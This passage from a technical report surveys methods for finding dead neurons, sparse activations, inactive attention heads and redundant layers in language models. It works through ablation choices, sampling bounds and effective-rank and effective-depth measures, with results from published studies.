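The study by Voita and colleagues is the usual starting point for counting silent neurons in language models. They examined OPT, a family of ReLU models from 2022, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their data consisted of over 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code, Reddit posts, proceedings of the European Parliament, court opinions and medical abstracts. They ran only forward passes and loaded one layer at a time, so even the largest model needed just one graphics processor.

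The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, including the layers of the 66-billion-parameter model where more than 70% of neurons were dead. The second half was fully active. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. A single percentage for the whole model would have hidden the difference between the two halves, which is why step 6 is to report a result for each layer.

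Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that a large model can use a separate neuron for many of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers handle far more concepts, which are also more abstract, and have to spread each one over many neurons.

Voita and colleagues base their explanation partly on the neurons that do fire in the early layers. They call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appears. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, and each usually responds to variants of one word. A detector for a word that is missing from the sample would look dead. Voita and colleagues note that if some of the dead neurons are such detectors, this would support their explanation.

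In their search for token detectors, they left out the marker that opens each text because it caused most of the activations of many neurons. Counting both with and without this marker would show which neurons fire only on it. The sample should also cover the full length of text that the model accepts, because some neurons respond only to certain positions.

### What silence on 20 million tokens proves

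Suppose a neuron fires on a share $r$ of all tokens, and the tokens in the sample are independent. The probability that it stays silent on $n$ of them is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

This falls to 5% when $rn = \log 20$, or about 3, which gives the 95% bound of $3/n$ from the first section. For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 in 10 million. A neuron that fires at this rate would fire about 1,500 times in 10 billion tokens. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take a sample of 3 billion tokens in which the neuron never fires.

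The 95% confidence applies to each neuron separately. If a layer had 10,000 neurons that all fired at a rate of 1.5 in 10 million, about 500 of them would be silent throughout the sample. To be 95% confident about all 10,000, the investigator has to limit the error probability for each one to 0.05/10,000, which raises the bound to $\log(200{,}000)/n$, or 6.1 in 10 million.

Tokens in real text are not independent, because a document about chess contains many tokens about chess. If the 20 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, the sample has closer to 10,000 independent chances to include a rare subject. If a neuron never fires in this sample, we can conclude only that it fires in fewer than 3 documents in 10,000. If it fires on 100 tokens in each document where it is active, its overall rate could be as high as 1.5 in 100,000, which is 100 times the bound for independent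 tokens.

A sample of many documents is therefore better than the same number of tokens from a few long ones, and a report should also give the bound calculated from the number of documents. For neurons that fire only at the start of a text, only the number of documents matters, since each document has one start.

### Activations that are never exactly zero

In GELU and SwiGLU models, the number of silent neurons can depend heavily on the threshold. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports more dead neurons in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B than in later ones, but consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The paper suggests that those three families have few because they use SiLU, the activation function inside SwiGLU. A count of near-zero activations can't show whether SiLU keeps neurons in use or whether their outputs simply rarely reach zero.

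(The same paper found that quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, hardly changed the number of dead neurons. An investigator who is short of memory could therefore make a preliminary count on a compressed copy of the model.)

The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. In a SwiGLU neuron, dividing one set of incoming weights (the set that doesn't pass through SiLU) by 100 makes every activation 100 times smaller. Multiplying the outgoing weights by 100 then restores the neuron's contribution exactly. The model's output is the same, but a fixed threshold might now classify the neuron as silent. A better quantity to measure is the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream,

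$$c_u = |n_u|\,\|w_u\|$$

where $n_u$ is the activation and $\|w_u\|$ is the length of the neuron's row of outgoing weights. Dividing one by 100 and multiplying the other by 100 leaves $c_u$ unchanged.

Investigators usually set the threshold relative to the rest of the layer. The median is a steadier reference than the mean. In the previous section's four-neuron example, a rise in one neuron's activation made another count as dormant. The median stayed at 1, so a threshold based on it would not have moved. Whatever the reference, investigators should repeat the count at several thresholds. If the count barely changes between 1% and 10% of the median, there is a real gap between quiet and active neurons, but if it changes steadily, it mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

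### Dead neurons in two models trained with Muon

Dewulf and colleagues checked two released models for the neurons that Muon can leave almost untrained, by combining a median threshold with a gradient test. One was Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI. It uses the GeGLU activation function, which is SwiGLU with GELU in place of SiLU.

They froze the weights and passed data through the model for 1,000 steps, computing gradients as in training and keeping Muon's running average of them. Every 100 steps, they classified a neuron as dead if it met two conditions:

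- its leverage, which determines how large an update Muon would give it, was below 1% of the layer's average for both sets of incoming weights;
- its root-mean-square activation over the last 100 steps was below 5% of the layer's median.

They chose these thresholds because they worked well on models they had trained themselves, where they could follow each neuron through training.

The other model, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active on each token. Only its first feed-forward block is dense, and the counts below are for that block.

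| Dataset | Dead in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead in Laguna-XS.2, first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| High-quality web pages | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| Mathematics | 5,627 | 2,338 |

About 1.1% of the neurons in Rnj-1 are dead, compared with 28.6% in the first layer of Laguna. More than 90% of Rnj-1's roughly 5,630 dead neurons must be in the first ten layers or so. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in any later layer are dead, which allows for at most about 520 in those layers combined. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in Laguna's small experts, as they had predicted from the shape of the experts' weight matrices.

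At least 99.7% of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were dead on all four datasets, and agreement was just as close for Laguna. These neurons are therefore very unlikely to specialise in code, mathematics or ordinary prose. The agreement is weaker evidence that they don't respond to rare inputs, because such inputs could be missing from all four datasets.

The activation condition can also class a neuron as dead when the data contains its trigger. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a million and zero on all others, its root-mean-square activation is 0.01. In a layer with a median of 0.5, that is 2% of the median, so the neuron counts as dead. Its gradient is also zero on nearly every token, so its leverage may well be tiny too. Adding the largest activation to the test would distinguish it from a dead neuron.

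Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary. The two models' training data are not public, so the researchers had to use other datasets. They also had only the finished models, and a neuron that has learned a stable feature can receive small gradients because there is little left to correct. The activation condition partly protects against mistaking such a neuron for a dead one. In the later layers of Rnj-1, a noticeable share of neurons had low leverage but large activations, and a test based on gradients alone would have counted them as dead.

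Muon can't be the only reason early layers have the most dead neurons, because the OPT models show the same pattern and predate Muon by two years. The surplus of neurons that Voita and colleagues propose as a cause would occur with any optimizer, so both causes may well contribute. Nobody has yet compared them in one model.

### Inactive on one token or on all tokens

Activation sparsity means that most neurons are silent or nearly silent on any given token. It can occur even if no neuron is dead, meaning silent on every token. For example, if a layer has four neurons and each fires on a different quarter of the tokens, 75% of the neurons are inactive on each token, but none is dead. In the sparse transformers of Cetin and colleagues, more than 99% of the neurons in a layer were inactive on an average token, but only about 30% were dead.

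*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures activation sparsity in models whose activations are never exactly zero. For each token, the method keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share $p$ of the layer's total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values of the activations 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 10. With $p = 0.9$, the method keeps 5, −3 and 1 and sets the other three to zero, so the sparsity is 50%.

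They then lower $p$ until the model's accuracy falls to 99% of its original value. The sparsity at that point is the critical sparsity. Unlike a count of small activations, it depends on what the model can lose without much harm and requires no fixed threshold. The table gives the average critical sparsity over benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge, both for the gate's output and for the neuron's full activation (the gate's output times the other weighted sum).

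| Model | Gate output (%) | Full activation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 22.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 42.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 53.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2 | 65.7 |

Larger models usually tolerate more sparsity, although Qwen2.5-32B tolerates less than Qwen2.5-14B. Models also tolerate much more sparsity in the full activation than in the gate output. An investigator who records only the gate output will therefore miss many neurons that contribute little, because a moderate gate value can be multiplied by a value close to zero.

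Gemma3-27B can lose 74% of its activations per token, but the rule chooses which ones to drop anew each time, so an engineer could not necessarily delete 74% of its neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues tracked these choices in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that refines a whole text over many steps. The share of inactive neurons stayed near 80%. The set of retained neurons changed only gradually from one step to the next, but its overlap with the set from the first step soon declined.

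The amount of sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, the critical sparsity of the full activations was 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 51% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that thresholds tuned on one dataset may not work on another. Training also affects sparsity. The version of Gemma3-27B trained to follow instructions reached 84%, ten percentage points more than the original.

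Averages can also hide differences within a layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 on each token. Its average critical sparsity was similar from layer to layer, but some experts were far above the average. For a mixture-of-experts model, step 6 should therefore include results for each expert and the number of tokens that reached it, because an expert that received few tokens had fewer chances to activate.

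Very large activations can distort the rule. If one neuron has an activation of 1,000 and 999 others have 0.1 each, the large one accounts for 91% of the total. With $p = 0.9$, the rule keeps only that neuron and reports a sparsity of 99.9%, regardless of what the others contribute. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect this effect in some layers of Gemma3-27B, and warn that thresholds set with such values present may be unstable on unfamiliar data.

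### Why counting neurons misses unused directions

Suppose two neurons both have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same four tokens. Neither is silent, constant or rarely active. But the difference between their activations is always zero, so the layer uses only one of the two directions these neurons provide. Checking each neuron separately can't reveal the unused direction.

Directions matter even more in the residual stream. Voita and colleagues explain that the activation function works on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so a feature can lie along any combination of channels.

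To find unused directions, an investigator subtracts each neuron's mean activation and computes the covariance matrix of the activations. The eigenvalues of this matrix, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, are the variances along the perpendicular directions that PCA finds. An eigenvalue of zero means that the activations never vary along the corresponding direction.

Exact zeros are rare in large models, so researchers often summarise the eigenvalues by a single number. Let $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along direction $k$. Two common summaries are

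$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The effective rank, which has the same form as the perplexity of a codebook, equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if the variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions.

Take four neurons whose activations have variances of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 along four perpendicular directions. Their shares of the total variance are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The sum in the exponent is 0.708, so the effective rank is $e^{0.708} \approx 2.03$. The participation ratio is $10^2/(64 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 100/65.5 \approx 1.53$. This is lower than the effective rank because squaring gives the largest variance more weight.

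Measuring neurons one at a time can miss this. If the directions are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2 to give it length 1, every neuron has a variance of (8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 2.5. All four neurons look equally active, although 80% of the variance lies along one direction.

Published values of effective rank are hard to compare because papers use different formulas. Szatkowski and colleagues use the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if the means are zero. With singular values, the effective rank in the example is about 3.3 instead of 2.03.

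The result also depends on whether the investigator subtracts the means. Suppose the layer has a constant offset of 10 along the fourth direction. Without subtraction, the offset adds 100 to the last value, and the four values become 8, 1, 0.5 and 100.5. The effective rank by the variance formula falls to 1.41 and the participation ratio to 1.19, although the activations vary as before. In a model with massive activations, a low effective rank might mostly reflect a few large constants.

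The number of tokens also limits the effective rank, because $n$ tokens can't span more than $n$ directions. Gemma3-27B has 21,504 neurons in each feed-forward layer and Gemma3-1B has 6,912. On a batch of 2,000 tokens, the effective rank could reach at most 9% of the layer's width in the larger model and 29% in the smaller one. Szatkowski and colleagues computed the effective rank separately for each batch and found that it falls relative to layer width as models grow. If their batches had fewer tokens than the layers have neurons, this limit could account for part of that trend.

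In their results, effective rank also failed to predict how much sparsity a layer tolerates. Gate outputs and full activations had similar effective ranks, but the full activations tolerated much more sparsity in every model they tested. They conclude that effective rank alone may not be enough to judge sparsity tolerance.

### Low variance does not prove disuse

A model may still use a direction that has low variance. The direction may hold a large constant that the model needs, like neuron B in the first section. It may carry a rare signal. A value of 10 on one token in a million adds only 0.0001 to the variance, and adding a fifth direction with that variance to the example would change the effective rank by less than 0.001. Later layers may also amplify the direction. If its variance is 0.01 and the next layer multiplies its values by 100, it contributes a variance of 100 there.

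High variance does not prove use either, since the next layer may give the direction a weight of zero, as with neuron C.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) test low-variance units in Mamba. Mamba models replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at every token. Each "subspace" in the paper appears to be a single coordinate of this state's output, since the smallest model has 768 subspaces and its vectors have 768 entries. In this report's terms, these subspaces are closer to channels than to directions.

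The paper applies Voita and colleagues' definition of "dead" to these coordinates. It considers both a coordinate's largest activation and how often it activates, because a coordinate may reach a high value only rarely. The share of dead coordinates fell with depth, as in OPT and Rnj-1, and only a small fraction of coordinates had consistently low activations.

Mohan and colleagues also amplified groups of coordinates in one layer of the smallest model, which has 130 million parameters, and measured its accuracy at predicting the next token on an instruction-following benchmark. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.0% when they amplified randomly chosen coordinates, to 46.5% when they amplified the low-variance ones, and to 33.5% when they amplified the high-variance ones.

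If later layers ignored the low-variance coordinates, amplifying them would have changed nothing. The experiment covers only one layer of one small model. It also doesn't show how much the model relies on the small variations in these coordinates, because some of them may hold large constants, and multiplying a constant shifts everything that depends on it. Replacing each coordinate with its average would measure the reliance on variation, because it removes the variation and keeps the constant.

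## Testing whether inactive neurons, heads and layers matter by removing them

Low activity suggests that a component may be unused but doesn't prove it. To test this, an investigator runs the model once as normal and once with the component's output replaced by another value, then compares the results. The test is easy to run, but the result depends on the replacement value and on which other components are still in place, so a careless test can make a vital component look unused.

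### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Let $c(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $\ell(x, v)$ be the model's loss on $x$ when the value $v$ takes its place. The effect of the ablation is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x, v) - \ell(x, c(x))\big]$$

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$. Mean ablation sets $v$ to the average of $c$ over the reference data. Resampling ablation sets $v = c(x')$, where $x'$ is another input chosen at random.

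Zero ablation treats zero as the absence of a signal. This assumption suits a ReLU neuron that usually outputs zero, but not a component whose normal output is a large constant, like neuron B in the first section. Zero can also be a signal. If a neuron normally outputs 1 and drops to 0 only where a quotation ends, zeroing it signals the end of a quotation at every token.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which removes the variation and so tests whether the model uses it. The test is unreliable when the average is a value the component never outputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, so its average is 5. A later neuron that responds only to values near 5 is normally inactive but fires on every input after mean ablation. The resulting damage does not reflect how the model normally works.

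The average activation may also differ by position. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, about 2,557, occurs at only one or two tokens of a text. Replacing it with the average over a 2,000-token text would reduce it to about 3 at most, which is close to zeroing it. The investigator needs a separate average for such positions.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with one the component produces on another input. As with the swap test for latent variables, that value may not be able to occur alongside the rest of the current input. What the test measures also depends on which other input is chosen. If both inputs are computer programs, the swap preserves whatever the component contributes to programs in general and removes only what is specific to the current one.

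Resampling usually does more damage than mean ablation because it adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. If the output depends linearly on a component with variance $s^2$, and the model otherwise predicts perfectly, mean ablation gives an average squared error of $s^2$ and resampling gives $2s^2$, so the two numbers should not be compared directly. The methods fail in different ways, so a component that passes all three tests is a much safer candidate than one that passes only one.

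### Two neurons that feed a maximum

Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(0, x)$, and the model outputs the larger of their activations. The reference data are $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last column gives the average result when one neuron takes its value from each of the four inputs in turn.

| Input | Normal output | One neuron zeroed | Both zeroed | One set to its average | One resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
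| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Zeroing either neuron changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. An engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, but deleting both destroys the output.

Mean ablation and resampling do change the output when applied to one neuron, because the replacement value is sometimes larger than the correct answer. This change is misleading as evidence that the neuron matters, since the remaining neuron still carries all the information about $x$.

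Anyone who plans to delete a set of components therefore has to test removing the whole set at once. This is also faster than testing every pair, since a layer of 5,632 neurons has about 16 million pairs. If the output stays intact, the investigator can delete the whole set. If it doesn't, the investigator removes each half separately. If the output stays intact both times, the halves back each other up, and the investigator can delete one half and continue testing the other with the first half gone.

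Removing a group of components can be harmless even when removing one of them alone is not. If one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5.

### When later parts compensate

In the example with the maximum, the backup neuron does the same thing whether or not its twin is present. In language models, removing a component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that ablating an attention layer in a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups.

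In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, but its size varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Part of the repair comes from the transformer rescaling the residual stream to a fixed length before the final prediction. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 in the direction that favours the right answer and 3 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 5 and the rescaled answer component is 0.8. One head supplies 2 of the 4. Removing that head leaves components of 2 and 3, so the length falls to 3.6 and the rescaled answer component falls to 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the answer component would have fallen to 0.4. Rescaling therefore recovers more than a third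 of the drop, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda trace another part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

Running the ablation twice separates a head's own contribution from the model's response to its removal. The first run holds every later component at its original output, which gives the head's direct effect. The second lets the later components recompute, which gives the total effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the head contributes to the output, but later components compensate when it is removed. The total effect is enough for someone who only wants a smaller model, but understanding what the head does also requires the direct effect.

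### How an attention head does nothing

A head computes a score $s_i$ for each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight, but it can still produce a small output by putting nearly all the weight on a token with a very short value vector. For example, if the first token has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0, the first token gets 97% of the weight. If its value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1, the output has a length of at most about 0.04.

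A token that attracts attention in this way despite having little meaning is called an attention sink. It is usually the first token of the text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on an artificial language of 64 characters to study how sinks arise. Most characters depended only on the one before. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger.

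The trained head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, copying became worse than random guessing, but predictions of ordinary characters did not get worse. The head therefore mattered only at the triggers.

Their mathematical analysis explains why the pattern becomes so extreme. When the model predicts well without the head, the value vectors of ordinary tokens only disturb the prediction, so training moves attention to the token with the smallest value vector. As that token receives more attention, its value vector becomes the main disturbance, and training shrinks it further. Replacing softmax with a ReLU-based rule removed the sinks in the artificial task, as predicted.

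Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama-2-7B. In head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero), attention falls on a sink for Wikipedia text but on other tokens for GitHub code. Zeroing the head hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia text but clearly raised it on code. An engineer who tested only on Wikipedia text would have seen small outputs and little effect from ablation, and would have deleted a head that the model needs for code.

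They chose this head because it is easy to describe when it is active. Many other heads also switch between active and inactive, but under conditions that are harder to describe, so an investigator may not know which data to try.

### How many heads are inactive

Attention patterns are easy to plot, so researchers have often used sinks to find inactive heads. But an attention pattern doesn't show the value vectors. If the first token in the example above had a value vector of length 1, the head would add a nearly constant vector of about that length at every token, much as neuron B adds a constant. A head can also spread its attention over many tokens and still output almost nothing if all their value vectors are short.

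Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared scores based on each stage of the computation.

| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | it puts much of its attention on the first token |
| Average entropy | it concentrates its attention on few tokens |
| First-token value norm | the first token's value vector is short |
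| Average value norm | the value vectors are short on average |
| Last-token output norm | its output at the last token is small |
| Average output norm | its output is small on average over all tokens |

Each score also has a version divided by the average score of the other heads in the layer, for 12 scores in all. The division matters because typical scores differ between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

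The scores flag different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The two most similar sets had 58% of their combined heads in common. Except for the normalised version of first-token weight, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any other score were also flagged by first-token weight.

They then ran 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU and zeroed the flagged heads. For each score, they looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

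| Model | Heads zeroed, by first-token weight (%) | Heads zeroed, by the best other score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

A head's average output norm relative to its layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. This makes sense because a head affects the rest of the network only through its output.

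The method chooses which heads to zero separately for each input. A head that is inactive on one question may be active on the next, so the 12% is not the share of heads that an engineer could delete. The same is true of activation sparsity in neurons. The method also saves no computation as it stands, because it has to compute a head's output to determine whether that output is small.

The gap between the two columns is probably a little too wide, because the right-hand column uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the same benchmark that supplies the result, while the left-hand column uses only one score. On the other hand, zeroing can't reveal heads that output a large constant, so the 12% may leave out heads that would pass a mean-ablation test.

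The choice of score also affects which layers appear to contain the inactive heads. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to flag 15% of heads on each of three benchmarks. Scoring by first-token weight flagged mostly later-layer heads on MMLU, including more than 60% of the heads in layer 23, but many early-layer heads on PIQA, including more than half of those in layer 3. The share of heads flagged in each layer was much more stable across benchmarks with the output norm, although equal shares don't prove that the same heads were inactive on each benchmark.

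They also report that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of the scores, and conclude that it leaves attention behaviour mostly intact. However, the share of heads they could zero rose from 8% before fine-tuning to between 19% and 21% after it in OLMo-2-7B, and fell from 17% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B. How much a model depends on its heads can therefore change even when the scores stay similar, so the removal test needs repeating after fine-tuning.

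### Heads that can output exactly zero

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with a function that allows a head to switch off completely:

$$\mathrm{softpick}(s)_i = \frac{\max(e^{s_i} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_j |e^{s_j} - 1|}$$

With softpick, attention scores of 2, −1 and −1 give weights of about 0.83, 0 and 0. If all the scores are negative, all the weights are zero. Zuhri and colleagues trained softpick models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters and found no attention sinks in either. One head had a strong sink in the softmax model. In the softpick model, that head produced only zeros on one text and attended to specific tokens in two other texts.

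The denominator includes negative scores so that they still receive a gradient, but this works only if at least one score is positive. When every score is negative, each weight is zero and stays zero after a small change to any score. The head then receives no gradient at that token, just as a ReLU neuron receives none when it is silent.

Zuhri and colleagues counted dead heads by running 5 million tokens through checkpoints from throughout training. They called a head dead if its largest output was below one millionth on at least 95% of tokens. The share of dead heads peaked at 10,000 steps, then fell from 17.19% to 9.11% in the smaller model and from 42.87% to 20.90% in the larger one. Many heads therefore recovered, perhaps because earlier layers changed or because the heads were still learning from the tokens on which they were still active.

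They also masked the dead heads in the finished models, using this threshold and a looser one of 0.01. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Threshold | Dead heads (%) | Perplexity on encyclopedia text | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | no masking | – | 26.47 | 37.01 |
| 340M | 0.000001 | 9.11 | 65.42 | 19.02 |
| 340M | 0.01 | 22.66 | 79.07 | 18.88 |
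| 1.8B | no masking | – | 20.94 | 44.48 |
| 1.8B | 0.000001 | 20.90 | 21.47 | 44.46 |
| 1.8B | 0.01 | 50.39 | 21.43 | 43.68 |

Masking half of the heads in the larger model made almost no difference, but masking 9% of the heads in the smaller one halved its accuracy. Replacing outputs of less than a millionth with zero could hardly do that, so the damage almost certainly comes from tokens on which the masked heads were active. The definition allows a "dead" head to be active on up to 5% of tokens, or 250,000 of the 5 million.

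Softpick matches softmax at 340 million parameters but falls behind it at 1.8 billion. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that dead heads are part of the reason. Their other proposed explanation is that softpick gives low weights in long texts. The masking result shows that the finished larger model doesn't need its dead heads, but it doesn't show what those heads would have learned if they had stayed active.

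### Skipping whole layers

Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so an investigator can skip a layer by setting its entire contribution to zero, which is called zero ablation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used this method in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* to find out which layers build on one another.

They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. They recorded the stream $h_l$ at every layer, skipped one layer, recorded the new stream $\bar h_l$, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer had changed:

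$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

The measure for each pair of layers was the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but affected the prediction of the current token about as much.

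Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

These results also bear on self-repair. If the contributions of later layers hardly change when a layer in the second half is removed, those layers can't be compensating for it much. Compensation is more likely when an early layer is removed, because the later contributions do change. But a large change doesn't prove compensation, since the later layers may be working with worse inputs.

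Csordás and colleagues report a similar result from earlier pruning work, in which Gromov and colleagues removed about half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, though the model got worse at mathematics. An MMLU answer depends only on which of four letters the model gives the highest probability, so it can stay right even if the prediction gets somewhat worse. A written solution to a maths problem needs many correct tokens in a row. If removing layers makes one token in 200 wrong, and any wrong token spoils the answer, only 37% of previously correct 200-token solutions stay correct.

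The same layers can be redundant under one objective and necessary under another. An engineer who chooses layers to prune by their effect on later tokens will pick from the second half of the model, while ranking them by their effect on the current token does not favor that half. The result therefore depends on the calibration objective, which is the data and loss used to rank the layers.

### How much depth a model uses

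Researchers have tried to summarise layer use in a single number, the effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define it as the layer at which a model moves from building up information to refining its prediction. They locate that layer in three ways:

- *Direction*: layer contributions stop pointing against the residual stream and start pointing along it.
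- *Distance*: an early prediction, made by applying the model's output weights to the stream at that layer, comes within half of its largest KL divergence from the final prediction.
- *Overlap*: the five most likely tokens in the early prediction overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The table gives the position of this layer as a share of the total depth, on a set of school maths problems (GSM8K).

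| Model | Layers | Direction | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow. They also found that it did not increase in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, or on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues had likewise found that harder maths problems and questions with more steps did not shift the work to later layers.

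The measures are too rough for fine comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter model uses 73% of its depth by one measure and 94% by another. By the distance measure, one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model makes the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on a harder maths contest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. None of the three measures shows that a model doesn't need the layers after the transition, since their purpose may be to refine the prediction.

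A layer can have many dead neurons and still be essential because of its live ones. The pattern across layers is therefore compatible with the counts of dead neurons, which were highest in the first half of the network. In OPT-66B, a layer with 70% dead neurons still has thousands of live ones, and every later layer uses their output. An engineer might therefore remove many neurons from early layers and remove whole layers later in the network.

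### Architecture or training

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that a low effective depth can follow from the way a transformer adds things up. Their measure compares the residual stream at every pair of layers. If $S_{lm}$ is the similarity between the stream at layers $l$ and $m$, from 0 to 1, then

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l}\sum_{m} S_{lm}}$$

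where $L$ is the number of layers, both sums run over all of them, and each layer has a similarity of 1 with itself. If all the states are completely different, the result is $L$, and if they are all the same, it is 1.

Now suppose that every layer adds something of equal size and completely unrelated to what the others add. The stream after layer 2 is still half made up of what layer 1 added. In general, the similarity between layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, is $l/m$. The sum of $l/m$ over all pairs is $L(L-1)/4$. The denominator counts each pair twice and adds 1 for each layer, which makes it $L(L+1)/2$, so

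$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is always below 2. A 64-layer model in which every layer does new work would have an effective depth of 1.97, or 3% of its layers, but that would not mean the other 97% were wasted.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models, and 15 scored 20% to 44% below even this reference, mainly because the layers' additions resemble one another. But models with random weights scored in the same low range. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effective depth was 2.1% of the layers after training and 2.2% with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.6% and 3.5%. Because the measure barely distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, it can't be used to identify which layers have learned something useful.

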